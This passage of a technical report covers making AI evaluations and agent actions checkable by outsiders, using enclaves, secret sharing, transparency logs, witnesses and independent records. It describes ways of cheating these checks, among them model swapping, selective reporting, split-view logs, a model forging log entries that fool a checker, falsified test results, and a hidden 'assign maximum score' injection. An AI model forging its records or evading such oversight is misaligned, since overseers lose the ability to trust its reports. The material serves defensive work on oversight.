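3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's files can interfere with the program around them.
4. It outputs a single overall score, along with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the grading code and the requests.

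They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits:

| | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the gap with the GPU comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. Even so, this enclave would process the 20,000 tokens in about three hours for $1.16, compared with 193 days for BumbleBee. Compression also lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, from 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU to 51.4%.

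GPUs with built-in protection remove most of the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

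The enclave is faster, but it is a single point of trust. In the prototype, Amazon designed the enclave, signs its attestations and owns the building. A flaw in the enclave or a dishonest insider could expose the weights and requests and allow the score to be forged. With two servers and tags, an attacker would have to corrupt both servers to do this. Because of the physical attacks described earlier, the test shouldn't run on the developer's premises.

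Xue and colleagues propose combining the two methods. A small protected module next to the GPU in each server generates the keys on the spot, which cuts the estimated time for BERT-Base from 43.9 seconds to 3.8. The result is then safe even if the rest of one server is malicious. But the modules can read the hidden inputs, so this design also depends on the hardware.

Only the TEE is fast enough for routine tests of models with billions of parameters. If a developer and a regulator can't agree on a chip maker and a host to trust, they could use multi-party computation for a short test of a small model.

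### Whether the tested weights are the deployed ones

Even a perfect protocol proves only that the submitted weights produced 7 failures. The developer could submit a specially cautious model for the test and sell a different one. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can do this unnoticed because customers see only its interface's output.

Secrecy makes it harder to detect whether the developer has swapped in a different model. An auditor who holds the weights can hash them and compare the result with the hash of the model in use. With multi-party computation, nobody outside the developer has the whole file. If the developer publishes the hash, it can split one model into shares and hash another. The servers could compute the hash on the shares, but common hash functions consist of bit-by-bit operations, which are the least efficient kind to compute on shares, and the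 file may hold billions of weights.

TEEs have an advantage in tying replies to the audited model. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design, the machine that serves customers also runs in an enclave. It refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the one in the audit, and it attests to each reply along with the audit score. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, uses an open-source server program that hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in its attestation. Customers can read the program to check that it does this correctly, without seeing the weights. Proofs such as FlashProve can also tie replies to particular weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers have their own reason to adopt such measures, because they would also reveal tampering by an insider.

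If the developer refuses all of these, the regulator can add harmless control questions to the private test and ask the public service the same questions. Very different answers would suggest a swap. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the models are the same, since two versions of a model may differ only on dangerous requests, and the regulator can't send those to the public service without showing them to the developer.

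## Keeping a log that no single operator can rewrite

Even when a test is run in an enclave or on secret shares, the score ends up in a file, and whoever keeps the file can change it later. Cryptographic commitments help only if other people have kept copies of them. A transparency log is an append-only list of records with a Merkle tree that lets outsiders check that no existing record has changed, without keeping copies of the records.

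### From four records to six

Suppose the developer runs such a log itself. It starts with R1 to R4, the four records from the earlier Merkle tree example, which together contain 12 failures. Six of them are in R3. The developer signs a short statement containing the log's name, the number of records and the root of the tree. This statement is a checkpoint. (It has nothing to do with the saved copies of a model that share the name.)

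After another test, the developer appends R5 and R6:

```
                  root6 = H(root4, c)
                 /                   \
       root4 = H(a, b)            c = H(h5, h6)
        /           \               /       \
 a = H(h1, h2)  b = H(h3, h4)   h5=H(R5)  h6=H(R6)
   /      \        /      \
  h1      h2      h3      h4
```

The old tree is now the left branch of the new one. The developer signs a second checkpoint with size 6 and root6.

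The inclusion proof for R3 grows by one hash, to h4, a and c. A consistency proof shows that the new log still contains all the old records, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who kept the first checkpoint needs only the hash c, which they hash with root4 and compare the result with root6. If the developer has since altered R3, the left branch has a different hash, and the developer can't find a value of c that makes the result match root6.

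Most consistency proofs are longer, because the old tree is seldom a complete branch of the new one. If a seventh record arrives, the new root is H(root4, H(c, h7)) and the proof consists of root4, c and h7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the general method and an upper limit on the length of a proof, which is 21 hashes for a million records. It also uses different prefixes for records and pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

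### One log with two histories

Both proofs only compare a checkpoint with records and checkpoints that the same person has received. A dishonest developer can exploit this by keeping two complete logs under one name.

Suppose the university has rerun the test and would recognise a false R3, and customers rely on the university to check the log. The developer gives the university a log in which R3 contains six failures, and gives customers a log in which R3 contains only one failure, for a total of 7. Whenever someone asks for a proof, the developer generates it from the log that person has seen before. Every proof is valid because entries have only been added to each log. The developer has signed two checkpoints with the same size but different roots, which is evidence of cheating, but this comes to light only if a customer and the university compare their checkpoints.

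Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can get round their checks this way, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Rasmus Dahlberg, who works on the log system Sigsum, wrote on its mailing list in June 2026 that past incidents with certificate logs include split views, late entries and a possible theft of keys.

Users could check that they have all seen the same log by comparing checkpoints, which engineers call gossip. But this fails for a device that an attacker has cut off from everyone else. Dahlberg's example is the locked iPhone from the San Bernardino attack, for which the FBI wanted Apple to write special software in 2016. Whoever holds such a phone controls everything it receives, so it can't compare checkpoints with other phones and needs a proof it can check by itself.

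### What a witness checks

Syta and colleagues proposed witness cosigning in 2015. In this method, independent witnesses sign each statement before any client accepts it. The client can check their signatures offline, so the method also protects an isolated phone. To get a false statement accepted, an attacker must either corrupt enough witnesses or show them the statement and risk exposure.

Syta and colleagues designed their system, CoSi, for thousands of witnesses. The witnesses form a tree, and each combines the signatures from those below it with its own. The combined signature typically takes up about 100 bytes, and a note of which witnesses were offline lets the client decide whether enough signed. In tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Collecting a separate signature from each witness became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

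Current systems usually have no more than 15 witnesses, so separate signatures are good enough. Many use a common protocol from C2SP, a project that publishes open cryptographic specifications. According to the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness has to remember only the latest checkpoint it cosigned for each log. When the developer's log grows from four records to six, the witness does the following:

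1. It receives the old size, the consistency proof c and the new checkpoint from the developer.
2. It checks the developer's signature and confirms that the last checkpoint it cosigned had size 4. If the sizes differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record.
3. It hashes its own stored root4 with c and compares the result with the new root. If the log hasn't grown, the root must be the same as before.
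4. It saves the new checkpoint, and only then returns a cosignature with the date and time.

If the developer later sends this witness the customers' version of the log, step 3 fails because the stored root4 came from the university's version. The witness may keep the rejected request as possible proof of misconduct, since the developer signed it.

The witness must compare sizes and save the new checkpoint in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, the developer could send requests for sizes 5 and 6 at once, and the witness might approve both against its stored size of 4. If it then saved 6 and then 5, its stored checkpoint would no longer cover R6, and it could later sign a log with a different sixth record.

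*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a cosignature as a statement that, at the given time, the cosigned version was the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen. The witness isn't vouching that R3 is true, or even that the log has behaved correctly until now, because the cosignature may be the witness's first for that log, as the Sigsum developer Niels Möller pointed out. If the same witness has cosigned two versions, it is also vouching that everything in the smaller one is still in the larger one.

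Witnesses also don't store the records. If the developer deletes R3 and keeps only h3, it can still produce valid checkpoints, and no witness will detect the deletion. *Transparency Log Mirrors* describes a stronger role, the mirror, which signs a checkpoint only after storing the records and making them available to others. An evaluation log should have at least one mirror, because people may dispute a record years later. C2SP also recommends that new deployments use signatures that are secure against quantum computers, which take 2,420 bytes each instead of 64.

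### How many cosignatures to require

Suppose a client accepts a checkpoint only if at least k of n witnesses have signed it. The log's operator is corrupt, and so are f of the witnesses, who will sign both histories. Each of the n − f honest witnesses signs only one. The operator can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f cosignatures in total, and the two histories need 2k. A split view is possible when

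n + f ≥ 2k

so the log is safe as long as

f ≤ 2k − n − 1

It can also keep running with up to n − k witnesses offline.

| Rule | Corrupt witnesses tolerated | Outages tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 11 of 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 of 15 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 of 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 of 8 | 7 | 0 |

Under the 8-of-15 rule, the log's operator needs only one corrupt witness to create a split view. Seven honest witnesses sign the university's history, the other seven sign the customers' history, and the corrupt one signs both, which gives each history eight cosignatures. Under a 5-of-8 rule, the operator needs two corrupt witnesses. Three honest witnesses sign each history and the two corrupt ones sign both, so each history gets five cosignatures. If the rule requires fewer than half the witnesses, such as 7 of 15, a dishonest operator can create a split view even if every witness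 is honest.

Requiring all n witnesses to sign gives the anytrust case, in which one honest witness is enough because it will refuse to sign a second history. But a single outage stops the log. If each of 15 witnesses is offline 2% of the time, independently of the others, a 15-of-15 rule would delay 26% of checkpoints, while an 11-of-15 rule would delay about one in 120,000. If a witness shuts down permanently, clients that have the 15-of-15 rule built into their software would reject every new checkpoint until they got an update.

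Each extra outage that a rule allows lowers the number of corrupt witnesses it can withstand by two. When laboratories vote on a score, as in the earlier examples, the reduction is only one, because honest laboratories all report the true score. Honest witnesses can sign different histories, because each signs whichever one reaches it first.

Möller's table for Sigsum seems stricter. It recommends requiring signatures from at least 3 of 4 witnesses, 6 of 8 or 7 of 10, always more than two thirds. The table follows from the same inequality, but Möller assumes that corrupt witnesses can either sign both histories or refuse to sign anything. The log keeps running only if at most n − k witnesses refuse. For the rule to withstand the same number of double signers, n − k must be at most 2k − n − 1, so k must be greater than 2n/3.

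A 5-of-8 rule, for instance, withstands three witnesses that refuse to sign, but only one that signs two conflicting versions of the log. A 6-of-8 rule withstands any two corrupt witnesses. Withstanding even one corrupt witness takes at least four witnesses in total. Syta and colleagues connect this to a classic result that a group of computers generally needs 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them send false information.

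The Sigsum developers nevertheless chose 8 of 15 as a starting point for one of their logs. The 15 witnesses were identical devices called ArmoredWitness. Möller explained that an attacker could split the log's view by compromising the log and one device, but still considered the rule reasonable because the easiest attack would be through the devices' software updates, which could just as easily compromise all 15. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold the devices, but that one Google team, TrustFabric, is the "reputational unit" behind all of them. The 15 devices are therefore one trust domain against a malicious update, and a higher threshold would have made outages more likely to stop the log without protecting it from that attack.

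Software that counts signatures must also check that they come from different trust domains. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a program that verifies signatures for Sigstore, a software-signing service. A user could require entries from two or more logs, but the program didn't check that the entries came from different log operators, so one compromised log could satisfy the rule by itself. Version 1.2.0 fixed this.

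### Readers and monitors need the same witnesses

The formula assumes that everyone applies the same rule to the same witnesses, but customers and the university, which monitors the log by reading its records, could use different thresholds. If customers require j of n witnesses and the university requires m of the same n, any group that satisfies the customers shares at least j + m − n witnesses with any group that satisfies the university. The log is safe if j + m − n is greater than f.

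Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives an example in which clients require cosignatures from 3 of 10 witnesses and monitors require 8. The two groups are guaranteed to share only one witness, so the arrangement is safe only if no witness is corrupt. To tolerate one corrupt witness, monitors would need 9 cosignatures. Different thresholds let customers accept a checkpoint quickly while the university waits for slower witnesses. But the university needs a way to get the extra cosignatures, which the C2SP protocol had not yet specified in April 2026.

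If customers and the university trust entirely different witnesses, the developer can show one history to the customers' witnesses and another to the university's. Every check will pass, even if every witness is honest. Likewise, if the standards body adds a record and receives a proof from witnesses that the customers ignore, the customers' history may not contain that record. All the parties should therefore agree on a list of witnesses before anyone writes the first record.

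Möller suggested in 2022 that witnesses could make split views harder to maintain by requesting checkpoints anonymously. The developer would have to commit to a checkpoint before learning which witness had asked, so it could easily give a witness the wrong version of the history. In the C2SP protocol, the log contacts the witnesses, which removes this protection.

The developer can also deceive the university without creating a second history. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack in which the monitor keeps getting an old checkpoint. The developer adds a false R5, which customers accept, but gives the university the checkpoint for size 4 every day, as if nothing had been added since. The log has only one history and every witness has followed the rules, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards.

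Timestamps on the cosignatures solve most of this problem. The university can reject any checkpoint whose cosignatures are more than, say, two days old, and an honest witness that has signed size 6 won't put a new date on size 4. The developer must then get fresh cosignatures every day, even if the log hasn't grown. The age check is easy to forget, and Valsorda left it out of the first version of the keyserver, then later added it in about 15 lines of code.

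### Who runs witnesses in 2026

A witness needs few resources to run because it stores so little. IPng Networks, a network company, has tested one with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. The Witness Network collects public witnesses and keeps an open list of logs, which the witnesses load automatically. The operator of a new log asks to join by submitting a few lines of text.

Most of these witnesses aren't ready for serious use. In April 2026, Google was running one witness for development and one for staging, which is testing before production, and was still preparing a production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, a staging witness and a production witness still under construction, with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a third staging witness, which shares a machine with the company's certificate logs and doesn't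 page anyone when it fails.

Sigsum, which logs signed checksums of files such as software releases, is further along. Its tools now include named policies, which are ready-made lists of logs and witnesses with a rule for how many must sign. Sigsum released the first named policy with production logs and witnesses in version 0.13.0. Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum* that a released policy should never change, so that old proofs stay valid, and that stronger policies get new names.

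This first production policy uses two logs, run by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses, run by the same two companies and Tillitis. All three have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. If the parent company is the adversary, both logs and all three witnesses count as one trust domain, whatever threshold the policy sets.

Valsorda's keyserver has a different overlap, because his company, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. The service lets people look up each other's encryption keys by email address, and its log lets them detect an operator that hands out false ones. Clients require cosignatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google, Mullvad and Geomys. A 2-of-3 rule tolerates no corrupt witnesses, so Geomys could create a split view without anyone's help. Its own witness would sign both histories, Google's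 would sign one and Mullvad's the other. Clients could prevent this by requiring cosignatures from both Google and Mullvad, with or without one from Geomys. The keyserver is a demonstration that uses test witnesses, but other people may well copy its policy.

Adding a log can take little work. Valsorda added the log, its privacy protections and the witnesses in fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting the cosignatures takes less than a second.

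Because so few production witnesses are available, an evaluation log should probably have its own. The university, the auditor and the standards body could each run one. Running a witness is much less demanding than operating a server for secret sharing, because a witness holds no secret except its signing key, and an outage only delays the next checkpoint. If customers require all three cosignatures, the developer can't show them different versions of the log unless all three organisations are corrupt.

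### Several logs or a blockchain

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, relies mainly on using more than one log. A certificate authority issues certificates to vouch for websites' encryption keys. Major browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with signed promises from at least two logs to record it. According to Syta and colleagues, an attacker therefore needs the keys of one certificate authority and two logs to use a false certificate secretly.

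Those keys don't have to belong to three organisations. Sectigo, a large certificate authority, uses one log run by Google and one that it runs itself, according to a message quoted in the discussion *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026). Rob Stradling replied for Sectigo that it has always used a fixed list of logs, set by hand. An attacker who controlled all of Sectigo's systems would need to control only one more log, Google's.

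A promise is also weaker than an inclusion proof. A dishonest log operator can promise to record a certificate and never do it, and the browser will still accept the certificate. Someone who has kept the promise can later demand a proof, but by then the attack may be over. Adding a log also takes more storage than adding a witness, because each log stores every record it accepts, but it improves availability. Notes on the Debian wiki from a 2025 meeting recommend more than one log for this reason, along with several witnesses.

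Website certificates may eventually move to witnesses too. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, has each certificate authority run its own log and cosigners sign the log's checkpoints. Cosigners can also mirror the log.

The developer could instead publish each checkpoint on a public blockchain. Everyone who follows the chain sees the same entries, so the university and the customers would compare their logs with the same root. Thousands of servers would all have to accept a change to a large public chain's history. But customers must follow the chain or trust someone who does, so publishing there doesn't help an isolated phone. The developer must also pay a fee and wait for confirmation. It is also hard to tell how many trust domains the chain has, because a company such as Blockdaemon can run many of the servers.

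A blockchain also solves a harder problem than an evaluation log needs to solve. Its servers must agree on one history and keep going even if someone proposes two. A log's witnesses don't communicate with one another. If the developer gives one history to eight of 15 witnesses and another to the remaining seven, neither gets the 11 cosignatures it needs, and the log can't grow until people resolve the conflict. Such a halt would be unacceptable for a currency, but it is tolerable for an evaluation log because the developer who caused it could have switched the log off anyway. A blockchain is worth the extra trouble mainly when the parties can't agree on a list of witnesses.

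### Somebody has to read the log

If the developer writes a false R3 from the start and shows it to everyone, all 15 witnesses will sign. They see only hashes, and they couldn't tell that the record was false even if they read it. Transparency.dev makes the same point about logs of device software, where a witness can't tell whether an update is genuine. Valsorda writes that transparency logs "are useless without monitoring". Here the university can detect the false record because it reran the test, but only if it reads R3.

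Even experienced companies find monitoring difficult. Dahlberg cites an unauthorised certificate for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service, as evidence that it isn't always easy to keep a monitor working. Too many alerts are also a problem, because people stop reading them. Dahlberg helped write a monitoring tool, silentct, partly to reduce the number of alerts.

A monitor has to download the whole log to guarantee that it hasn't missed anything. This is easy for a log of a few thousand evaluation records but a serious burden for a log of the web's certificates.

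Customers who check only an inclusion proof can also be misled by an outdated record. Suppose the developer logs a result of 7 failures, finds a grading error and logs a correction to 12. The first record stays in the log, so its proof is still valid, and a customer who receives only that record won't learn of the correction. Valsorda and others are developing an index that would let the customer's software confirm that it has the latest record on a subject, and they expected it to be ready by the end of 2026. Without such an index, the software can download the later records and look for a correction.

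## Recording AI evaluations and agent actions so that outsiders can check them

Witnesses can confirm that nobody has changed a log entry since the developer wrote it, but not that the recorded event happened or that the developer logged every event.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent's record can pass a hash-chain check and still be false. The experiment used aider, a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks with software tools). An agent's record normally comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and the tools. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider's harness, then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

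Records can also have gaps when nobody means to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In tests with GPT-5.5, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs left records that looked complete but were missing tool calls.

### Before the run: fixing what will count

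Before an evaluation starts, the developer should log a commitment to the model's weights, the requests, the settings, the grading code and the stopping rule, which states how many runs there will be and when someone may cut one short. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI research agents that also fixes in advance the statistical analysis and the rule for choosing which result to report.

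With these commitments in the log, the developer can't loosen the grading rule after seeing 12 failures or keep adding easy requests until the failure rate falls.

The commitment is useful only if its date can be trusted, so someone other than its maker should hold it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes locking the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, so that any tampering would be visible in the history. But whoever controls a Git repository can rewrite its history and choose the dates, and only people who already have a copy will notice. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each evaluation log records the version of the code that produced it and whether the code had unsaved changes. The researchers planned to add an outside registry and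 timestamps in their next series. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives full credit only to developers that state whether they registered beforehand, in public or with a credible third party, how they would interpret possible results.

The developer can still run the requests repeatedly in private, adjust the model or the prompts, and only then register a plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that this is tempting because AI experiments are easy to rerun. In its template, researchers attest that they haven't started collecting data, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee compliance. A stronger safeguard is for the evaluator to keep the requests secret, as in the private tests described earlier, and release them only after the developer's commitment is in the log.

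The developer could also log hashes of 20 different plans and later reveal only the plan that turned out well. The log should therefore number the plans, and the rules should require the developer to reveal all of them.

### During the run: logging every start

Suppose each of the 100 requests in a run has an independent 12% chance of producing a failure. A single run then gives 7 or fewer failures about 7.6% of the time. If the developer runs the test several times and reports only the best result, every answer in the published record is still genuine, but the chance of reporting 7 or fewer failures rises to 33% with five runs and 79% with 20.

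To prevent this, the developer logs a numbered start entry before sending the first request, and later an end entry that records whether the run finished, crashed or was cut short, and why. Reuel and colleagues ask for much the same in their evaluation cards, including failures, retries and dated explanations of any departure from the plan.

Ning and colleagues show how a single missing run can change a study's conclusion. To test whether an AI research agent had needed its experiments to reach a result, they gave 96 fresh agents the same starting material without the experimental findings. None matched the original score, so they estimated with 99% confidence that the chance of a match was below 4.7%. If they had hidden one successful run, the true limit would have been about 6.6%, above their maximum of 5%. Under their rules, one success would also have refuted the claim that the agent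 needed its experiments. In another part of the study, they could analyse only 59 of 60 planned pairs of runs, and they reported that part as inconclusive.

Runs can also go wrong because the provider changes the model halfway through. The software in the physics study checks the model name returned with each answer and stops if it isn't the expected one. This catches an unannounced update, but not a provider that returns a false name.

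Logging the start of each run doesn't expose a run that the developer never logged. Someone else must have a record of that run, such as a cloud company's usage records or the evaluator's list of when it released the requests. Ning and colleagues include such outside records in their design for formal audits, but they collected their own audit records locally and marked each result as not formally certified.

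### After the run: committing, sampling and publishing

When the run ends, the developer puts all 100 answers into a Merkle tree, along with whatever a second party needs to repeat the run exactly, and logs the root. The developer then can't change an answer after learning which ones the auditor will check. But the answers might not have come from the model, because the developer can hash an invented refusal in the same way as a real one.

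The auditor detects invented answers by replaying requests. After the root is in the log, the auditor alone draws a random sample of requests and reruns them on the committed model. If another model had produced all the answers, this would reveal it almost at once. A small sample can miss a few altered answers, but with only 100 requests the auditor can replay them all.

Finally, the developer publishes the result, the opened commitments, the list of starts, and inclusion proofs against a checkpoint with enough cosignatures. This stops the developer from giving different customers different results or quietly withdrawing a bad one, but not from selling a different model than the one evaluated.

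Schnabl and colleagues prevent this last fraud with the serving enclave described earlier, which fetches the audit's attestation from a transparency log. A common and honest reason for the audited model to differ from the one customers use is that the developer had to compress it to fit into the audit enclave. To cover this case, Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave do the compression and publish an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions. A customer can then check that the audited version came from the one they are using. The two versions still behave a little differently, so the audit score is good evidence about the full model but not a measurement of it. In a test of toxic outputs, the compressed model had a rate of 2.4% and the uncompressed one 2.6%.

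### Six claims about agents

People can notice a missing answer in an evaluation because the number of requests is known. An agent at work may send three emails in a day or 300, so nobody can tell from its log alone whether an email is missing from it.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, start from the claims that companies make about their agents. A claim is auditable if four things are fixed before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails at once. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six common claims:

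| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one in our documentation | Run records that identify the model, tools and controls, matched with the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | The log, compared in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every recorded route |
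| A person approves every external transmission | A user-approved permission from a separate server, covering the exact action and valid at the time | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, checked against the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hashes checked against a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |
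| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The last claim shows why a baseline is necessary. Zhao and colleagues tested rules for spotting agents with more permissions than their task needs. The rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every agent scored 0.601.

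An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim about logging every external action, getting human approval or following a policy. The records support the claim if they cover every action and every action complies. They contradict it if they establish at least one violation. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The same paper gives an example, with invented records, of a firm that says a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes one log, the server that issues permissions writes another, and the mail gateway records every delivery.

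- **All three agree.** The gateway delivered one email four seconds after the server recorded the approval, with the same recipient and hash. That email complied.
- **A click without a permission.** For another email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed it, but the server's complete log has no matching permission. This one email contradicts the March claim.
- **A lost log.** The firm lost the server's log for the hour of a third email. The permission may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable.
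- **One email too many.** The agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway delivered four. The agent may have left one out, or a person may have used the same account. This email is undecidable too.

Signatures cannot show whether the agent's log is complete. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In a second case, it also sent an unapproved email but did not log it. The log is identical in both cases, including its signatures and hashes, so a test that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second case. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to prove that nobody can soundly support a claim about all of an agent's actions if a violation could leave the independent records unchanged. Contradicting such a claim is easier because one violation is enough to disprove it.

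In this case, the firm's own teams run the permission server and the gateway. Those teams are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but if the firm itself is dishonest, all three logs belong to one trust domain. A customer who distrusts the firm needs a record from outside it, perhaps from the recipients' mail servers.

### A record the agent doesn't write

Dai and colleagues built a record of agent actions that outsiders can check without trusting the agent framework, and measured how well it works. They first examined 16 existing frameworks and found that none kept such a record. Three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote itself, and the other 13 did not keep even that.

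Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect tampered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers which records had been tampered with. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

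The paper's own method works because a harness must call the model and act on the computer. A logging program outside the harness records all traffic with the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A script then compares this log with the harness's record to find events missing from that record, as well as entries with no match in the outside log, which were invented or rewritten.

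The strictest test used comparison rules fixed before any of the records were created. The script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added text in 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when using only the exceptions listed beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and adding exceptions reduced the number of false alarms to one. The script will probably need similar adjustment for a new type of agent before auditors can trust its alarms.

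Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass the script's check. Newly written text never passed, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked in all 35 attempts, because the script checked only that the sentence had occurred. After a one-line fix that let each occurrence count only once, all 50 new attempts failed.

A harness can also give the model false test results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the traffic record contained the false results too. The record of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because a failing program ends with a different exit code. That record is still limited, because an exit code doesn't show what the program printed.

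All this assumes that whoever keeps the outside record is honest. If the developer runs both the agent and the logging program, it can rewrite both records. But the company that serves the model has its own copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved that copy for 708 calls, and every one matched their record byte for byte. An auditor who can get the copy directly from the model company doesn't have to trust the agent's operator, unless the operator is the model company.

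### What "logged" means when a machine crashes

A log can lose records even when its operator is honest. Programs usually pass a new record to the operating system, which keeps it in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails before that write, the record is lost, even though the program has already reported it as logged.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what it costs to close this gap. The study's software, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. In buffered mode it returns the receipt while the record may still be only in memory, and the receipt says so. In the two synchronised modes it waits until the operating system reports that the record is on the disk. (One saves the record's contents, the other also the file's details, such as its date.)

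Beshane combined these three modes, and one with no records, with three prompt sizes and one, four or eight parallel workers. Each combination ran 20 times in random order, which makes 720 runs of 1,000 timed requests. With four workers and medium-sized prompts, an Apple M4 Pro gave these results:

| Mode | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
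| Buffered record | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Synchronised, contents | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Synchronised, contents and details | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. Adding workers didn't help, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to about 32 with eight.

Beshane tested recovery from damaged and half-written files but didn't count the records lost in real power cuts. In buffered mode, if the operating system holds records for five seconds, a power cut at full speed would erase about 136,000 of them. In the synchronised modes, every record with a receipt should survive, provided the disk has actually saved what it reports as saved.

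For an evaluation of 100 requests, synchronising every record adds less than half a second with one worker, so it is worth doing. A busy service could save records in groups to reduce the number of disk writes, or synchronise only the most important decisions.

After a crash, RuntimeGuard-AI discards an incomplete last record but will not start if an earlier record is damaged or a sequence number is missing. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took about a second. A client who has kept a receipt can demand the matching record. But the operator could restore an old copy of the whole log, in which every number is still in sequence. RuntimeGuard-AI doesn't defend against this, but a witness that stores the log's latest size could detect it.

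### Scoring grant applications

Kemal Bicakci of Istanbul Technical University combines attestation with a log in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. A funding agency wants a language model to help score applications. Applicants mustn't learn the scoring rules in detail, because they could write for the model instead of for merit, but a rejected applicant should be able to have the score checked. The design works as follows:

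1. The agency hashes each application as it arrives. It then removes hidden text, which may contain instructions such as "assign maximum score", notes anything suspicious, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. A TEE loads the approved model and scoring rules, and checks that it has received the cleaned version.
3. The TEE signs a bundle containing the output, the hashes of the application and the output, the attestation, and the time from an outside timestamping service.
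4. The bundle goes into a transparency log. Human reviewers see the score but make the decision themselves.

An appeals body can compare the attestation with the list of approved hashes that the agency published in a transparency log when it adopted the policy. It can also confirm that the file is the one the applicant sent and that nobody has changed the output.

The attestation stops an employee from raising a friend's score after the model has produced it, and the log stops the agency from deleting the bundle later, but neither shows that the score is fair.

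Two gaps are easier to close. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so an appeals body has to repeat it to check that the agency didn't remove a strong paragraph along with the hidden text. The agency could also score one application several times and log the result it prefers. Giving each applicant a numbered receipt and allowing only one bundle per number would prevent this if the TEE or an outside party enforces the limit.

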